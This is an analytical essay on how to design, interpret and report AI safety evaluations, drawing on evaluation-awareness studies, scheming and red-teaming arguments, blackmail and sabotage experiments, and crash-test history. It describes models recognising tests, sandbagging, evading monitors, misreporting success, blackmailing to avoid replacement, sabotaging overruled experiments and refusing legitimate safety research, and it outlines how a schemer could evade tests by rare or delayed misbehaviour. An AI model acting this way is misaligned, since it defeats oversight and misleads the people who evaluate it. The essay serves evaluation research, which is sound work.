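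*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a similar split in six open models. The researchers built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one version told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference in the model's internal activations gave them a direction for "test". At the best layer of every model, this direction correctly ranked real chatbot conversations against questions from an honesty benchmark more than 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the benchmark contained no sign of awareness, and the probe was little better than a random direction at predicting which answers did. The probe may partly have detected differences in style, since benchmark questions and casual chat differ in many ways. Still, the lack of any sign of awareness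 in a model's answers is poor evidence that the model didn't recognise the test.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), part of a collaboration with the deception-testing group Apollo Research, traces where models' awareness of being tested comes from. While OpenAI trained its o3 model to be more capable, before any safety training, the share of safety-test runs in which o3 remarked that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though none of this training used safety tests. OpenAI suggests that thinking about how it will be graded helps a model get high rewards of any kind, which would make the habit hard to avoid.

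Later safety training had mixed effects. In a scenario that tempted o3 to falsify logs, reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says it cannot yet tell whether o3 learned to behave well for good reasons or only not to write down its reasoning about oversight. In a scenario that rewarded deliberate underperformance, misconduct and reasoning about graders and oversight both increased.

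For newer models, Anthropic also looks for awareness in the activations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for awareness in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A score of 6 is supposed to mean that awareness affected the model's behaviour. But cheema complains that the system card hardly describes what changed, or by how much, so a reader cannot correct for it. The complaint seems right, because after Hsu and Arnesen's results an evaluator can't simply assume that awareness makes a model look better.

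Chinese models, like American ones, are getting better at recognising safety tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, gave the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for evaluation awareness. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had scored near zero only months before.

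Apollo examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release but declined to give a formal assessment of its alignment, as Heidari and colleagues note, citing page 118 of Anthropic's system card. Preliminary tests had revealed no egregious misalignment, but the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further work, according to a passage quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*. A critic argues in *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* that the system card treated this as a procedural footnote when it should have been a cause for alarm. Apollo at least read the evidence correctly, because an evaluator who believes a test's pass factor is close to 1 should not report a pass.

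### Drawing tests from real use

The most direct remedy is to test a model on real requests from users. Anthropic took 9,000 random requests that its staff had made to Claude Code and reran them with Opus 4.6. Nothing was flagged as sabotage. By the rule of three, this puts the rate of detectable sabotage on such requests below about 1 in 3,000. The requests are realistic, but few of them would give a model a reason to sabotage anything or a chance to do much damage.

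OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation, works similarly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes identifying details, keeps the opening of each one and lets the new model continue from there. Evaluators can check the results after release, because the rates of bad behaviour in the simulation should match those in real use. A commenter on the LessWrong announcement, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, says that models voice suspicion less often in the simulation than in real use, at least when the tools are not simulated. The commenter attributes this to tool errors and other surprises, which make models wonder whether they are being tested even when they aren't. Including some of these surprises may therefore make a test more realistic.

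Developers can also build tests from real failures. After incidents led OpenAI to pause internal use of a long-running agent, the company turned the failures it had observed into evaluations. It found that models that improved on them also behaved more safely in production. This link to behaviour in production is better evidence that a test is valid than any measure of how real the test looks, although the approach covers only kinds of failure that have already happened.

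Failures in real use are common enough to study. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitors in about 2% and misrepresenting their success in another 2% or so. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work. A test drawn from similar sessions should catch some of these failures if the new model shares them.

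OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot use such data, because the conversations are private. They have to rely on public collections or, like AISI, on their own logs. They may also struggle to get help from the models themselves. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to write a program that would disguise evaluation prompts as ordinary requests, and it refused, saying that this would undermine safety evaluations. (Opus 4.6 refused 14% of a set of reasonable safety research requests, against around 60% for earlier models.)

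The usual check on realism, which AISI used, is to ask a model to tell the test from real use. The researcher Ivanov reports that a set of tests for scheming, called LURE, passed this check. But a model could answer wrongly in order to appear unsuspecting. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that probes and counts of remarks don't escape the problem, because researchers can only validate them against behaviour in real deployment, which the test was meant to predict.

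### Steering a model away from suspicion

If an evaluator can't make the test convincing but has access to the model's activations, they can try to use activation steering to make the model less likely to recognise it as a test. They find a direction in the activations associated with tests, as Heidari and colleagues did, and shift the activations away from it while the model works.

A talk published by FAR.AI, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes how Anthropic suppressed several internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had grown stronger during alignment training, including one for fake or suspicious content. The model then remarked much less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. This suggests that it had behaved well partly because it recognised the tests, and that its score without the suppression was too favourable.

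But steering is a crude intervention. When Heidari and colleagues used larger shifts, Qwen3-32B sometimes returned nothing. A model confused by steering may overlook a rule or write bad code, which a grader could mistake for malice. It may also pass the test because it is too incompetent to carry out a sabotage plan.

Random changes are a useful control here. The evaluator shifts the activations by the same amount in several random directions and repeats the test.

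| Misbehaviour after steering against awareness | Misbehaviour after random changes of the same size | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Stays the same | Awareness was holding it back |
| Rises | Rises as much | Disturbing the model causes it |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | Awareness made no difference, if steering really removed it and the model still works |

The second row is less clear-cut than it looks, because a random disturbance can also disrupt a model's concealment, as noise did in the sandbagging experiments by Taylor and colleagues. Reading the transcripts should help, because a disguised backdoor looks different from confused output.

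The last row requires two more checks. The evaluator should measure the model's general ability, as with other kinds of tampering. The evaluator should also use something other than a count of the model's remarks to confirm that its awareness of being tested has fallen, since steering might stop a model from mentioning its suspicions without removing them. Heidari and colleagues could not show much of a reduction in such remarks because their models so rarely mentioned tests to begin with, but steering the other way made three of the four models they steered mention tests more. A model trained to misbehave only when it sees no sign of a test would be a good positive control, because successful steering should bring out the misbehaviour.

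### Two models that no test can tell apart

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that behavioural tests have a limit that better scenarios cannot remove. Take an aligned model and another that behaves well only under test. The proof has three premises:

1. The evaluator sees the model's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. A model can act on clues that are correlated with being in a test.
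3. There are two possible models that behave identically in all the tested situations and differently in others.

If these hold, both models are equally likely to produce any given set of test results, so no rule based on the results can tell them apart, even with more tests of the same kind. Against this alternative, the detection rate equals the false alarm rate and the pass factor is 1.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that have to cross a grid without stepping in lava. In the test layouts, blue guardrails always mark the danger. One agent avoids lava everywhere, and the other takes risky shortcuts when there are few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In layouts that had guardrails only half the time, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48.4%.

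Santos-Grueiro also trained a small Llama model to give the label "refuse" when its instructions mentioned an evaluation and "comply" when they mentioned deployment. It made no errors on new requests. But when he reworded the instructions, it gave the right label only 15.9% of the time and usually gave neither. This shows that ordinary training can produce a model that responds differently when its instructions mention an evaluation, but not that it readily produces one that can reliably tell when it is being tested.

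The conclusion follows almost immediately from the third premise, that the two models exist, but the argument doesn't establish how likely the deceptive one is. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional and does not regard behavioural tests as useless. In practice, the result limits how much evidence a pass can provide. If a share s of the unsafe models an evaluator worries about would behave perfectly in the test, the detection rate can't exceed 1 − s, and the pass factor can't exceed 1/s. If s is a fifth, no amount of such testing can multiply the odds of safety by more than five.

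Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how differently a model can behave in the two settings:

largest difference in the rate of any behaviour ≤ √(2I)

Here I is the information, in nats, that the model's surroundings carry about whether it is in a test. If they carry none, the model has to behave the same way in tests and in real use. By similar reasoning, AISI's measure also limits the difference. If nothing could pick the simulation out of a pair more than 62% of the time, the rate of any behaviour could differ by at most 24 percentage points between simulation and real use. That limit would be useful for a model that misbehaves constantly, but it is far too loose for rare harms. To guarantee that a harm absent from the tests occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 real uses, even the best possible guesser would have to be right less than 50.05% of the time.

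Two proposals could make tests harder to distinguish from real use, though neither has experimental support yet. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) suggests removing descriptions of specific tests and monitoring systems from training data. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) proposes making real use look more like a test, so that a deceptive model never treats a situation as safe to misbehave in.

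### How much a clean record counts against scheming

A scheming model deliberately tries to get round its developer's safety measures. *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, examines whether a developer could rule out scheming by searching hard for situations in which the model does something terrible. Redwood thinks such a search could plausibly produce strong evidence that a model is scheming, but doubts that finding nothing could be strong evidence that the model isn't.

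Redwood imagines a developer who wants to block 95% of schemers and only 10% of honest models. If there is a 20% chance that the model is a schemer, this leaves a 1% chance of releasing one. Meeting both targets requires a pass factor of 18, which Redwood rounds to 20, and even a test as good as Test B reaches only 9. Redwood guesses that a behavioural search might reach 2 but would have great difficulty reaching 10.

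A scheming model could wait for evidence that nobody could have faked. It might misbehave only after reading a million tokens of plausible company work, including research papers written since its training. Better simulations make this strategy harder, but they would have to get a huge number of details right.

A schemer's other strategy could be to misbehave at random on a tiny fraction of inputs, which works even if the tests are too realistic for it to recognise. Redwood assumes that a developer can test a model on only about 0.1% as many inputs as it will receive in use. Suppose there are 1,000 tests and a million uses, and the model misbehaves on average three times in a million inputs. It has a 95% chance of misbehaving at least once in use and a 0.3% chance of being caught beforehand. The strategy fails if the model will have only a few chances to cause a catastrophe, because misbehaving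 so rarely would mean passing up most of them.

Testers who search hard enough can get almost any model to misbehave, so a failure may show only that the model is easy to confuse. Honest models also make strange mistakes, and it can be impossible to tell whether a security hole was deliberate. Developers then have to interpret ambiguous results about a product they want to release.

Redwood's argument assumes that the model can think of such a strategy and follow it every time it runs, without leaving traces. Redwood expects early versions of very powerful AI to be able to do this. The argument also assumes that testing methods will improve steadily over a few years, without a breakthrough. The figures of 2 and 10 are judgements.

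Evidence that a model cannot plan this well would directly undercut the argument. Anthropic tried to measure one such ability in Opus 4.6, the ability to misbehave so rarely that tests would miss it, but concluded that it had failed to bring out the model's full ability and had little confidence in the result. Researchers could also separate Santos-Grueiro's two cases, an aligned model and one that is only behaving well for now, if they could show that some feature inside the model reliably differs between them. He considers that an open problem.

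Redwood puts more trust in control, meaning safeguards that would prevent a disaster even if the model were scheming. The developer then has to show that the safeguards work, which is a question about the model's capabilities rather than its goals. Testers can play the schemer themselves, so recognising the test gives the model no advantage. Redwood also suggests continuing to red-team some systems after release, when testers can use real inputs instead of inventing convincing ones.

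## Setting the difficulty and raising it when everyone passes

A test can be too hard as well as too easy. Redwood warns that a hard enough search can make almost any model misbehave, and an evaluator learns nothing from a failure that a safe system would have been just as likely to produce. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a set of 85 visual tasks such as counting tangled loops, comes close to being too hard for models. The best of six leading models solved 9 tasks and Claude Fable 5 solved 3, while three people solved 96.1% on average. The exam clearly separates people from models but barely separates the models from each other, because a difference of six tasks out of 85 could well be chance. Whether a test is too hard therefore depends on which systems it has to tell apart.

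### The most informative level of difficulty

Exam designers have a formula for this. In item response theory, the statistical theory behind many standardised exams, a common model gives the probability P that a test-taker answers a question correctly as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The item information, roughly how precisely one answer pins down θ, is

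a²P(1 − P)

The term P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, where the outcome is least certain. If a test-taker has a 99% or 1% chance of answering correctly, the question gives only about 4% as much information as it would at 50%.

The information also depends on a. If a is zero, everyone has a 50% chance of success, as in a coin toss, so the information is zero even though the outcome is as uncertain as it can be. Doubling a quadruples the information at a given P.

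For a safety test, the evaluator wants to tell two groups apart, so the useful quantity is the expected information about which group a system belongs to. At even odds there is one bit of uncertainty, and a perfect test would remove all of it. An imperfect test removes on average

H((q1 + q0)/2) − (H(q1) + H(q0))/2

where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). (Kaur's bits measure the evidence from a pass that has already happened. These bits average over passes and failures before the test.) The table applies the formula to an invented ladder of five stress levels.

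| Level | Unsafe systems that fail | Safe systems that fail | Expected information (bits) | Pass factor | Probability of safety after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 0.001 | 1.01 | 33% |
| 2 | 30% | 3% | 0.11 | 1.4 | 9% |
| 3 | 80% | 10% | 0.40 | 4.5 | 11% |
| 4 | 97% | 60% | 0.17 | 13.3 | 38% |
| 5 | 99% | 97% | 0.004 | 3 | 49% |

The first level is too easy and the fifth too hard, so an evaluator would learn almost nothing from either. The third gives the most information. This would still be true if the evaluator were already 95% sure that the system was safe, although the amount would drop to 0.09 bits.

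A pass at the fourth level is much stronger evidence than a pass at the third, but much rarer. Safe systems fail the fourth level 60% of the time, and a system that fails still has a 38% chance of being safe, so most tests at this level would end in an ambiguous failure. Repeating the easier test can be a better way to get strong evidence. If the evaluator needs a pass factor of 100 and the trials are independent, two passes at the fourth level are enough, with a factor of 178, but a safe system gets both only 16% of the time. Four passes at the third level give a factor of 410, and a safe system gets all four 66% of the time. The fourth level makes more sense if each trial is very expensive, or if the developer can cheaply investigate a false alarm.

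An evaluator needs both columns of failure rates to choose a stress level, and so has to run positive and negative controls at several levels. Controls at only one level can't show whether a harder or easier test would have been better.

### Testing until something breaks

Testers can raise the stress on a system in steps until it fails and record the level at which it failed, rather than choosing one level in advance. They might increase the number of attempts an attacker gets, the amount of hostile training or the strength of the model's motive to misbehave.

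If a system that fails at one level of the invented ladder would also fail at every higher level, a first failure at the third level cuts the odds that the system is safe to about a seventh of their original value. A first failure at the fourth level multiplies the original odds by 2.9, and a first failure at the fifth multiplies them by 18.5. On average, climbing the whole ladder gives 0.43 bits of information, hardly more than the third level alone. The better reason to climb is that it shows how far the system is from failing.

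Suppose a bank's AI agent must never skip an identity check, and testers have a simulated customer ask it to skip the check 5, 10, 20 and then 40 times. The agent refuses in every trial with 20 requests but gives in during some trials with 40. If the most persistent real customers ask about 8 times, the agent's safety margin is at least 2.5 (20/8) and less than 5 (40/8). The evaluator should report 2.5, along with the estimate of how many times the most persistent customers ask and the number of trials at each step.

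If a system doesn't break at any level, the testers should check that the grader can register a failure before they report an unlimited margin.

A margin applies only to the kind of stress that the testers raised. Dexia's large capital margin did not help when it ran short of cash. The size of a margin also depends on the unit used to measure it. A car that survives a crash at 37 miles per hour instead of 31 has withstood 19% more speed but 42% more energy. The evaluator should use the unit that best tracks the harm.

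### What a failure under extreme pressure shows

In 2025, researchers argued publicly over failures that testers had produced by putting models under heavy pressure. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes experiments in which 16 models played an email assistant at a fictional company. The assistant learned from the company's emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In the harshest version, the company's new direction also conflicted with a goal in the assistant's instructions.

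Anthropic deliberately closed off the assistant's other options. The emails implied, for instance, that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the chief executive could not be reached. The researchers also kept revising the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. In the final version, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96 of 100 runs.

The harshest condition produced the headlines, but it wasn't the one that best separated the models. These are the blackmail rates for five of the 16:

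| Model | No threat, no conflict | Threat of replacement only | Threat and conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0% | 86% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 78% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | about 0% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0% | 1% | 65% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | about 0% | 9% |

Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 look fairly similar under full pressure and identical under none. They differ clearly only in the middle condition, where a threat alone was enough for one model but not the other.

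That July, the UK AI Security Institute published *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique that compared research on scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. The ape researchers had relied on anecdotes and unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues objected that the scenario in the blackmail experiments pressed the model hard and ruled out other ways to reach its goal. The results therefore gave little evidence of how often a model would resort to blackmail in the real world, and nobody knew whether it would do so in a less contrived situation.

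They also objected that many studies of scheming lack proper controls. In their view, perfect behaviour is a poor baseline because models make random mistakes without bad intent. They suggested giving a model similarly contradictory instructions about something harmless, such as which of two desserts to recommend. If the model wavered just as much, its wavering over a shutdown would look less like self-preservation and more like confusion about which instruction to follow.

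The researchers replied in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. Aengus Lynch, the lead author of the blackmail study, said the team set out to build a shocking demonstration to educate people about the risks. He denied that they had told the models to blackmail anyone, saying a model could always accept being replaced. His colleague Evan Hubinger pointed out that Anthropic had prominently described the work as stress-testing that didn't represent normal use. Sören Mindermann, another author, said the institute's criticisms applied more selectively than a quick reader might think, which the institute itself acknowledged.

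The complaint about controls is indeed weaker against this study than against some others. With neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, so the pressure clearly caused the behaviour. But that control doesn't answer the objection about realism, and it doesn't distinguish self-preservation from an attempt to follow a strongly worded goal. (In the version without a conflict, the models had no such goal, which makes Opus 4's 86% harder to explain that way.)

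The two sides were largely defending different claims. Anthropic concluded that current safety training does not reliably prevent this kind of behaviour. A reproducible failure is enough to establish that, however contrived the scenario. The failure also shows that the model's breaking point is below the pressure applied, but not how often the model would blackmail people in ordinary use. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in a real deployment. If a situation like this arose once in ten million uses, even a 96% blackmail rate would mean about one case of blackmail per ten million uses.

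The failure rates aren't a fair ranking either, because the researchers tuned the prompts on two Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that a similar search on other models might have found scenarios where those models did worse. It also warns of a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model may use the affair simply because the emails make it so prominent.

To connect such a failure to real use, researchers need to know how quickly the rate falls as the scenario becomes more ordinary. The Cambridge researcher José Orallo says in the Transformer article that finding one prompt that works isn't enough, and that safety researchers should ask how likely the behaviour is and what makes it likelier. A LessWrong post, *contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, defends the experiments but proposes measuring how long it takes people to bring out the behaviour. That would give contrived tests a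 breaking point too. If it took a hundred prompt revisions to bring out blackmail in one model and two in another, that difference would be more informative than the final blackmail rates.

### How crash testers raised the bar

The opposite problem is saturation, when nearly every system passes. Car safety offers a well-documented example of how to deal with it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, crashes new cars and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. When it introduced its side-impact test in 2003, about one car in five earned a good rating. By 2019, 99% did, and IIHS (2019) said that the ratings no longer helped buyers choose or showed manufacturers what to improve. Side impacts still accounted for 23% of deaths among people in passenger vehicles.

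A good test can become saturated. The cars had really become safer. Drivers of cars with a good side rating were 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of cars with a poor one. The old test could still identify a badly built car, but it couldn't distinguish between the cars people were now buying.

The IIHS decided how to harden the test by studying side crashes in which people had died or been seriously injured in cars with a good rating. Many of those crashes were more severe than the test, and many hit the car further forward. Its engineers tried both changes. Moving the impact forward lowered the injury readings on the dummies, so they kept only the increase in severity. They raised the speed from 31 to 37 miles per hour and the barrier's weight from 3,300 to about 4,200 pounds, which gave the impact 82% more energy.

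The IIHS also checked what the test measured. Each extra centimetre that the pillar between the doors moved inward was associated with a 3% higher risk of death in real crashes, so the IIHS kept that measurement and others like it. The old barrier was equally stiff all over, while the front of a real SUV punches into the middle of the doors. The engineers redesigned the barrier's surface because they wanted the changes manufacturers made to pass the test to also protect people on the road.

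All 20 small SUVs in the first round had good ratings in the old test. In the new test, one was rated good, nine acceptable, eight marginal and two poor, according to IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* (2021). The one good rating showed that a well-built car could pass, and later results in IIHS's *Most midsize SUVs perform well in new side test* confirmed that the new standard was achievable. The institute published old and new ratings together at first and planned to retire the old test in 2023, which gave everyone time to compare the two.

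The IIHS had made its frontal testing harder in a different way in 2012. Good ratings in the existing test had become "virtually ubiquitous", according to *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Monfort, 2023). The institute added a new kind of crash instead of raising the speed of that test. In the new crash, only a quarter of the car's front hits a rigid barrier, and the force misses the main beams that run along the car. *Development of a frontal small overlap crashworthiness evaluation test* (Sherwood, Mueller and colleagues, 2013) describes the 16 full-scale crashes, with three car models, used to develop the test. Of the first 11 luxury cars tested, two were rated good, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor (Claims Journal, 2012).

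A harder test also needs checking against the harm it is meant to prevent. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of cars rated good in the new frontal test were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. That difference is useful but much smaller than the 70% for the original side test, partly because the comparison covers all kinds of frontal crashes. A test can spread systems over its whole scale even if they differ much less in real-world harm.

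### Demanding the right answer every time

Testers can also make a test harder without writing harder questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, so by that measure the exam was nearly saturated when it came out.

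The stricter score requires a model to answer every question in a family correctly four times, or 16 correct answers in a row. On average, the same five models did this for 86% of families. The exam measures reliability, but the method would also work for safety.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 97.8% | 91.2% | 6.6 |
| Four tries at the same question, all correct | 97.5% | 87.8% | 9.7 |
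| Four tries at each of four variants, all correct | 92.4% | 63.0% | 29.4 |

Most of the extra difficulty came from the variants. Asking the same question four times lowered Opus 5.5's score by only 3.4 points, while adding the three variants lowered it by another 24.8. Failing one question was only a weak sign that a model would fail its variants, so each variant was largely a new trial. A safety evaluator with a fixed budget should spend more of it on variants than on repeats.

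Strict scoring makes the gap between the two models 4.5 times as wide, but it also widens the margins of error, so its advantage in telling the models apart is smaller than that. If we treat the margins as independent, the gap is about 2.2 times its own margin of error on single tries and 3.4 times under strict scoring.

Strict scoring also magnifies mistakes unrelated to the question. Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of tries, although the questions were harmless, and these refusals alone lowered its strict score by 4.4 points. In a safety test, stray grader errors would accumulate in the same way and raise the false alarm rate.

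Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a test panel had failed it. This rule favours questions with a wrong answer key, which every model fails and which therefore can't distinguish between models. So the researchers dropped 64 of the original 315 question families because fewer than three out of four people could solve the first question. They dropped another 115, nearly half of the remainder, after checks for ambiguity, wrong answers and faulty variants. Anyone who builds a test from cases that current models fail should expect to discard many of them.

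They then used item response theory to decide which questions to publish. Within each band of difficulty, they chose the 20% of questions that best separated stronger models from weaker ones, plus the variants of those questions. Models rank almost the same on these 112 questions as on the full exam, with a correlation of 0.97. The other 432 stay private so that developers can't train on them. Even so, Kelly and colleagues expect to need new questions regularly, because users will soon take for granted abilities that look impressive today.

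### Passing the old test without becoming safer

New questions that test dangerous capabilities can be expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that leading models were becoming too capable for routine hacking benchmarks. A client had asked the testing company EquiStamp for a "hard mode" version of one, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. At that price, a hundred flaws would cost $5 million to $10 million.

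Before paying for a harder test, an evaluator should find out why everyone passes the old one. Manufacturers designed their cars to do well in the side-impact test, but the airbags and stronger doors they added to pass it also saved lives. AI developers can train a model to pass in ways that don't make it safer.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to fix the behaviour from the blackmail experiments. The researchers generated thousands of scenarios much like the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on good responses to them. The average rate of misbehaviour in three scenarios, including blackmail, fell from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, it fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data. But training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misalignment on a separate set of automated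 audits.

Another data set contained only conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Training on it produced the same improvement on the original test with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in a broader assessment. Both kinds of training produced a model that passed the old test, and only the broader assessment could show which model was safer. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near-copies of the test is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

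A new scenario can restore some of the lost information. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put 12 models in charge of an experiment at a fictional AI company. In the scenario, the model had already objected to the experiment and its managers had overruled it. Each model went through the scenario 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs, Kimi K2.6 secretly interfered in one, and the other ten models never secretly interfered.

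The researchers separately counted runs in which a model interfered without permission but told the team. Opus 4.7 did this in 2 runs and Opus 4.6 in 13, so their results still differed even though neither model secretly sabotaged anything. Recording milder failures takes little extra work and delays saturation, much as the IIHS learns more from four ratings than it would from a pass or a fail.

The follow-up also interprets its numbers more carefully than the 2025 study does. Lynch and colleagues give a margin of error for every rate and say that 20 runs are too few to rank the models. A model that showed no secret sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 14%. They refined the scenario mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they warn that a low rate for another model may only mean they didn't find the version that would have made it fail.

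## Reporting a pass and judging one reported by others

Lynch and colleagues' margins of error let readers see how little 20 runs can prove. Safety reports often give readers less to go on. In a preliminary review, Kaur examined nine documents that leading developers published between 2023 and 2025, from OpenAI's GPT-4 report to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4. Only one harm rate came with exact numbers of both failures and trials, and no document showed how strongly the results of related prompts were correlated.

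### What a report has to disclose

Kaur's remedy is a template with 22 entries, which a developer would complete for every model and every category of harm. The most important ones cover:

- the harm, and who might cause it (an amateur with public tools, for example, or a criminal group)
- what counts as one trial: a prompt, a response or a whole attack campaign
- the number of trials and the number of failures, as whole numbers in that unit
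- the detection rate, and the flawed system on which the developer measured it
- the false alarm rate, or at least an upper limit on it
- the highest harm rate compatible with the result
- the strongest claim that these numbers support

Kaur says developers already have all the data the template needs. That seems optimistic for the detection rate, since the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had no positive control for its sabotage tests.

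Most of the remaining entries show how far the result extends. They include the number of responses per prompt, the correlation between related prompts, the model's consistency across rewordings of a request, and its resistance to kinds of attack the developer held back.

The template describes a single run, so it has no entry for runs that the developer left out. A developer that kept training until some checkpoint passed could fill in all 22 entries truthfully and still report a pass that is almost no evidence of safety. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for standard reporting, would have developers disclose whether they ran the evaluation on earlier versions without reporting it, whether the tested version differs from the released one, and any legal or strategic reasons for withholding results.

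Publishing some details of a test could help an attacker or spoil the test for later use. *Evaluation Cards* mentions cryptographic commitments as one way around this. Before the test, the developer publishes a short code computed from its secret plan. An auditor who later sees the plan can recompute the code and confirm that nobody has changed the plan since.

### Which claims the numbers support

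Kaur also gives a table of licensed claims, which shows how many independent trials a developer must run without a failure before making each claim. The columns give the harm rate of the unsafe system the test should rule out. An acceptable system has half that rate.

| Claim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate is below some stated limit | Any number | Any number | Any number | Any number |
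| The odds of safety have doubled | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| An unsafe system had less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds of safety have risen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds of safety have risen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A developer with 520 clean trials can claim a tenfold rise in the first column, which Kaur considers a stronger statement than any in current system cards. In the other three columns, the same developer can claim only that the harm rate is below about 1 in 174. The choice of column therefore matters as much as the number of trials. The right column depends on how bad the harm is and how many such requests the model will receive. For a harm that could kill thousands of people, ruling out a rate of 1 in 100 provides little reassurance.

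A developer can also change columns by changing the grader. If the grader counts borderline answers as harmful, the harm rate goes up and fewer trials are needed. Kaur regards more sensitive detection as the only way for an ordinary benchmark to detect a rare harm. But the claim is then about borderline answers, so the developer still has to argue that a model that seldom gives them is also less likely to give truly dangerous ones.

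In the last column, even doubling the odds takes more trials than Kaur considers feasible. For a harm this rare, Kaur wants the developer to state that clean results cannot certify the category and to name the other evidence it relies on. A report could say that 2,100 trials produced no harmful output, that this shows only that the harm rate is below about 1 in 701, and that the developer relies on restricted access or a proven control like Shkolnikov's to prevent the harm.

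Six days after releasing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The warning is true of any test, so it doesn't help a reader weigh this one. The same update clarified which of the alignment evaluations OpenAI had built after training. This is more useful because a test that didn't exist during training can't have guided the training.

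### A result from 2023

Kaur reviewed nine documents, including Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported 4 harmful cases in 328 prompts. The card is presumably the source of the one result with exact numbers, so it was a good disclosure by the standards of its time.

The card counts prompts instead of responses, which leaves the rate of harmful responses uncertain. If it counted a prompt whenever at least one of the five responses was harmful, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of all responses. The card mentions that about half of the responses were affected in one of the four cases, which shows that failures clustered on particular prompts but doesn't narrow the range much. Reporting the number of harmful responses as well would have removed the uncertainty.

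### A result from 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, in more than 200 pages. The table shows what it reports about three safeguard tests. The first test sends the model harmful requests directly. In the second, an outside company, Trajectory Labs, tried to get working exploits for known software flaws from the model. In the third, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, tried to get useful answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, which also have legitimate purposes.

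| | Direct requests | Trajectory Labs | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 16 policy areas, in seven languages | Working exploits | Harmful and dual-use information |
| Number of trials | Not given | Not given (74 hours, over 6,500 requests) | 200 questions |
| Failures | 0.47% on claude.ai, 5.33% without a system prompt | None by Fable 5.1 alone, four with a weaker model's help | 2, both dual-use |
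| Detection and false alarm rates | Not given | Not given | Not given |
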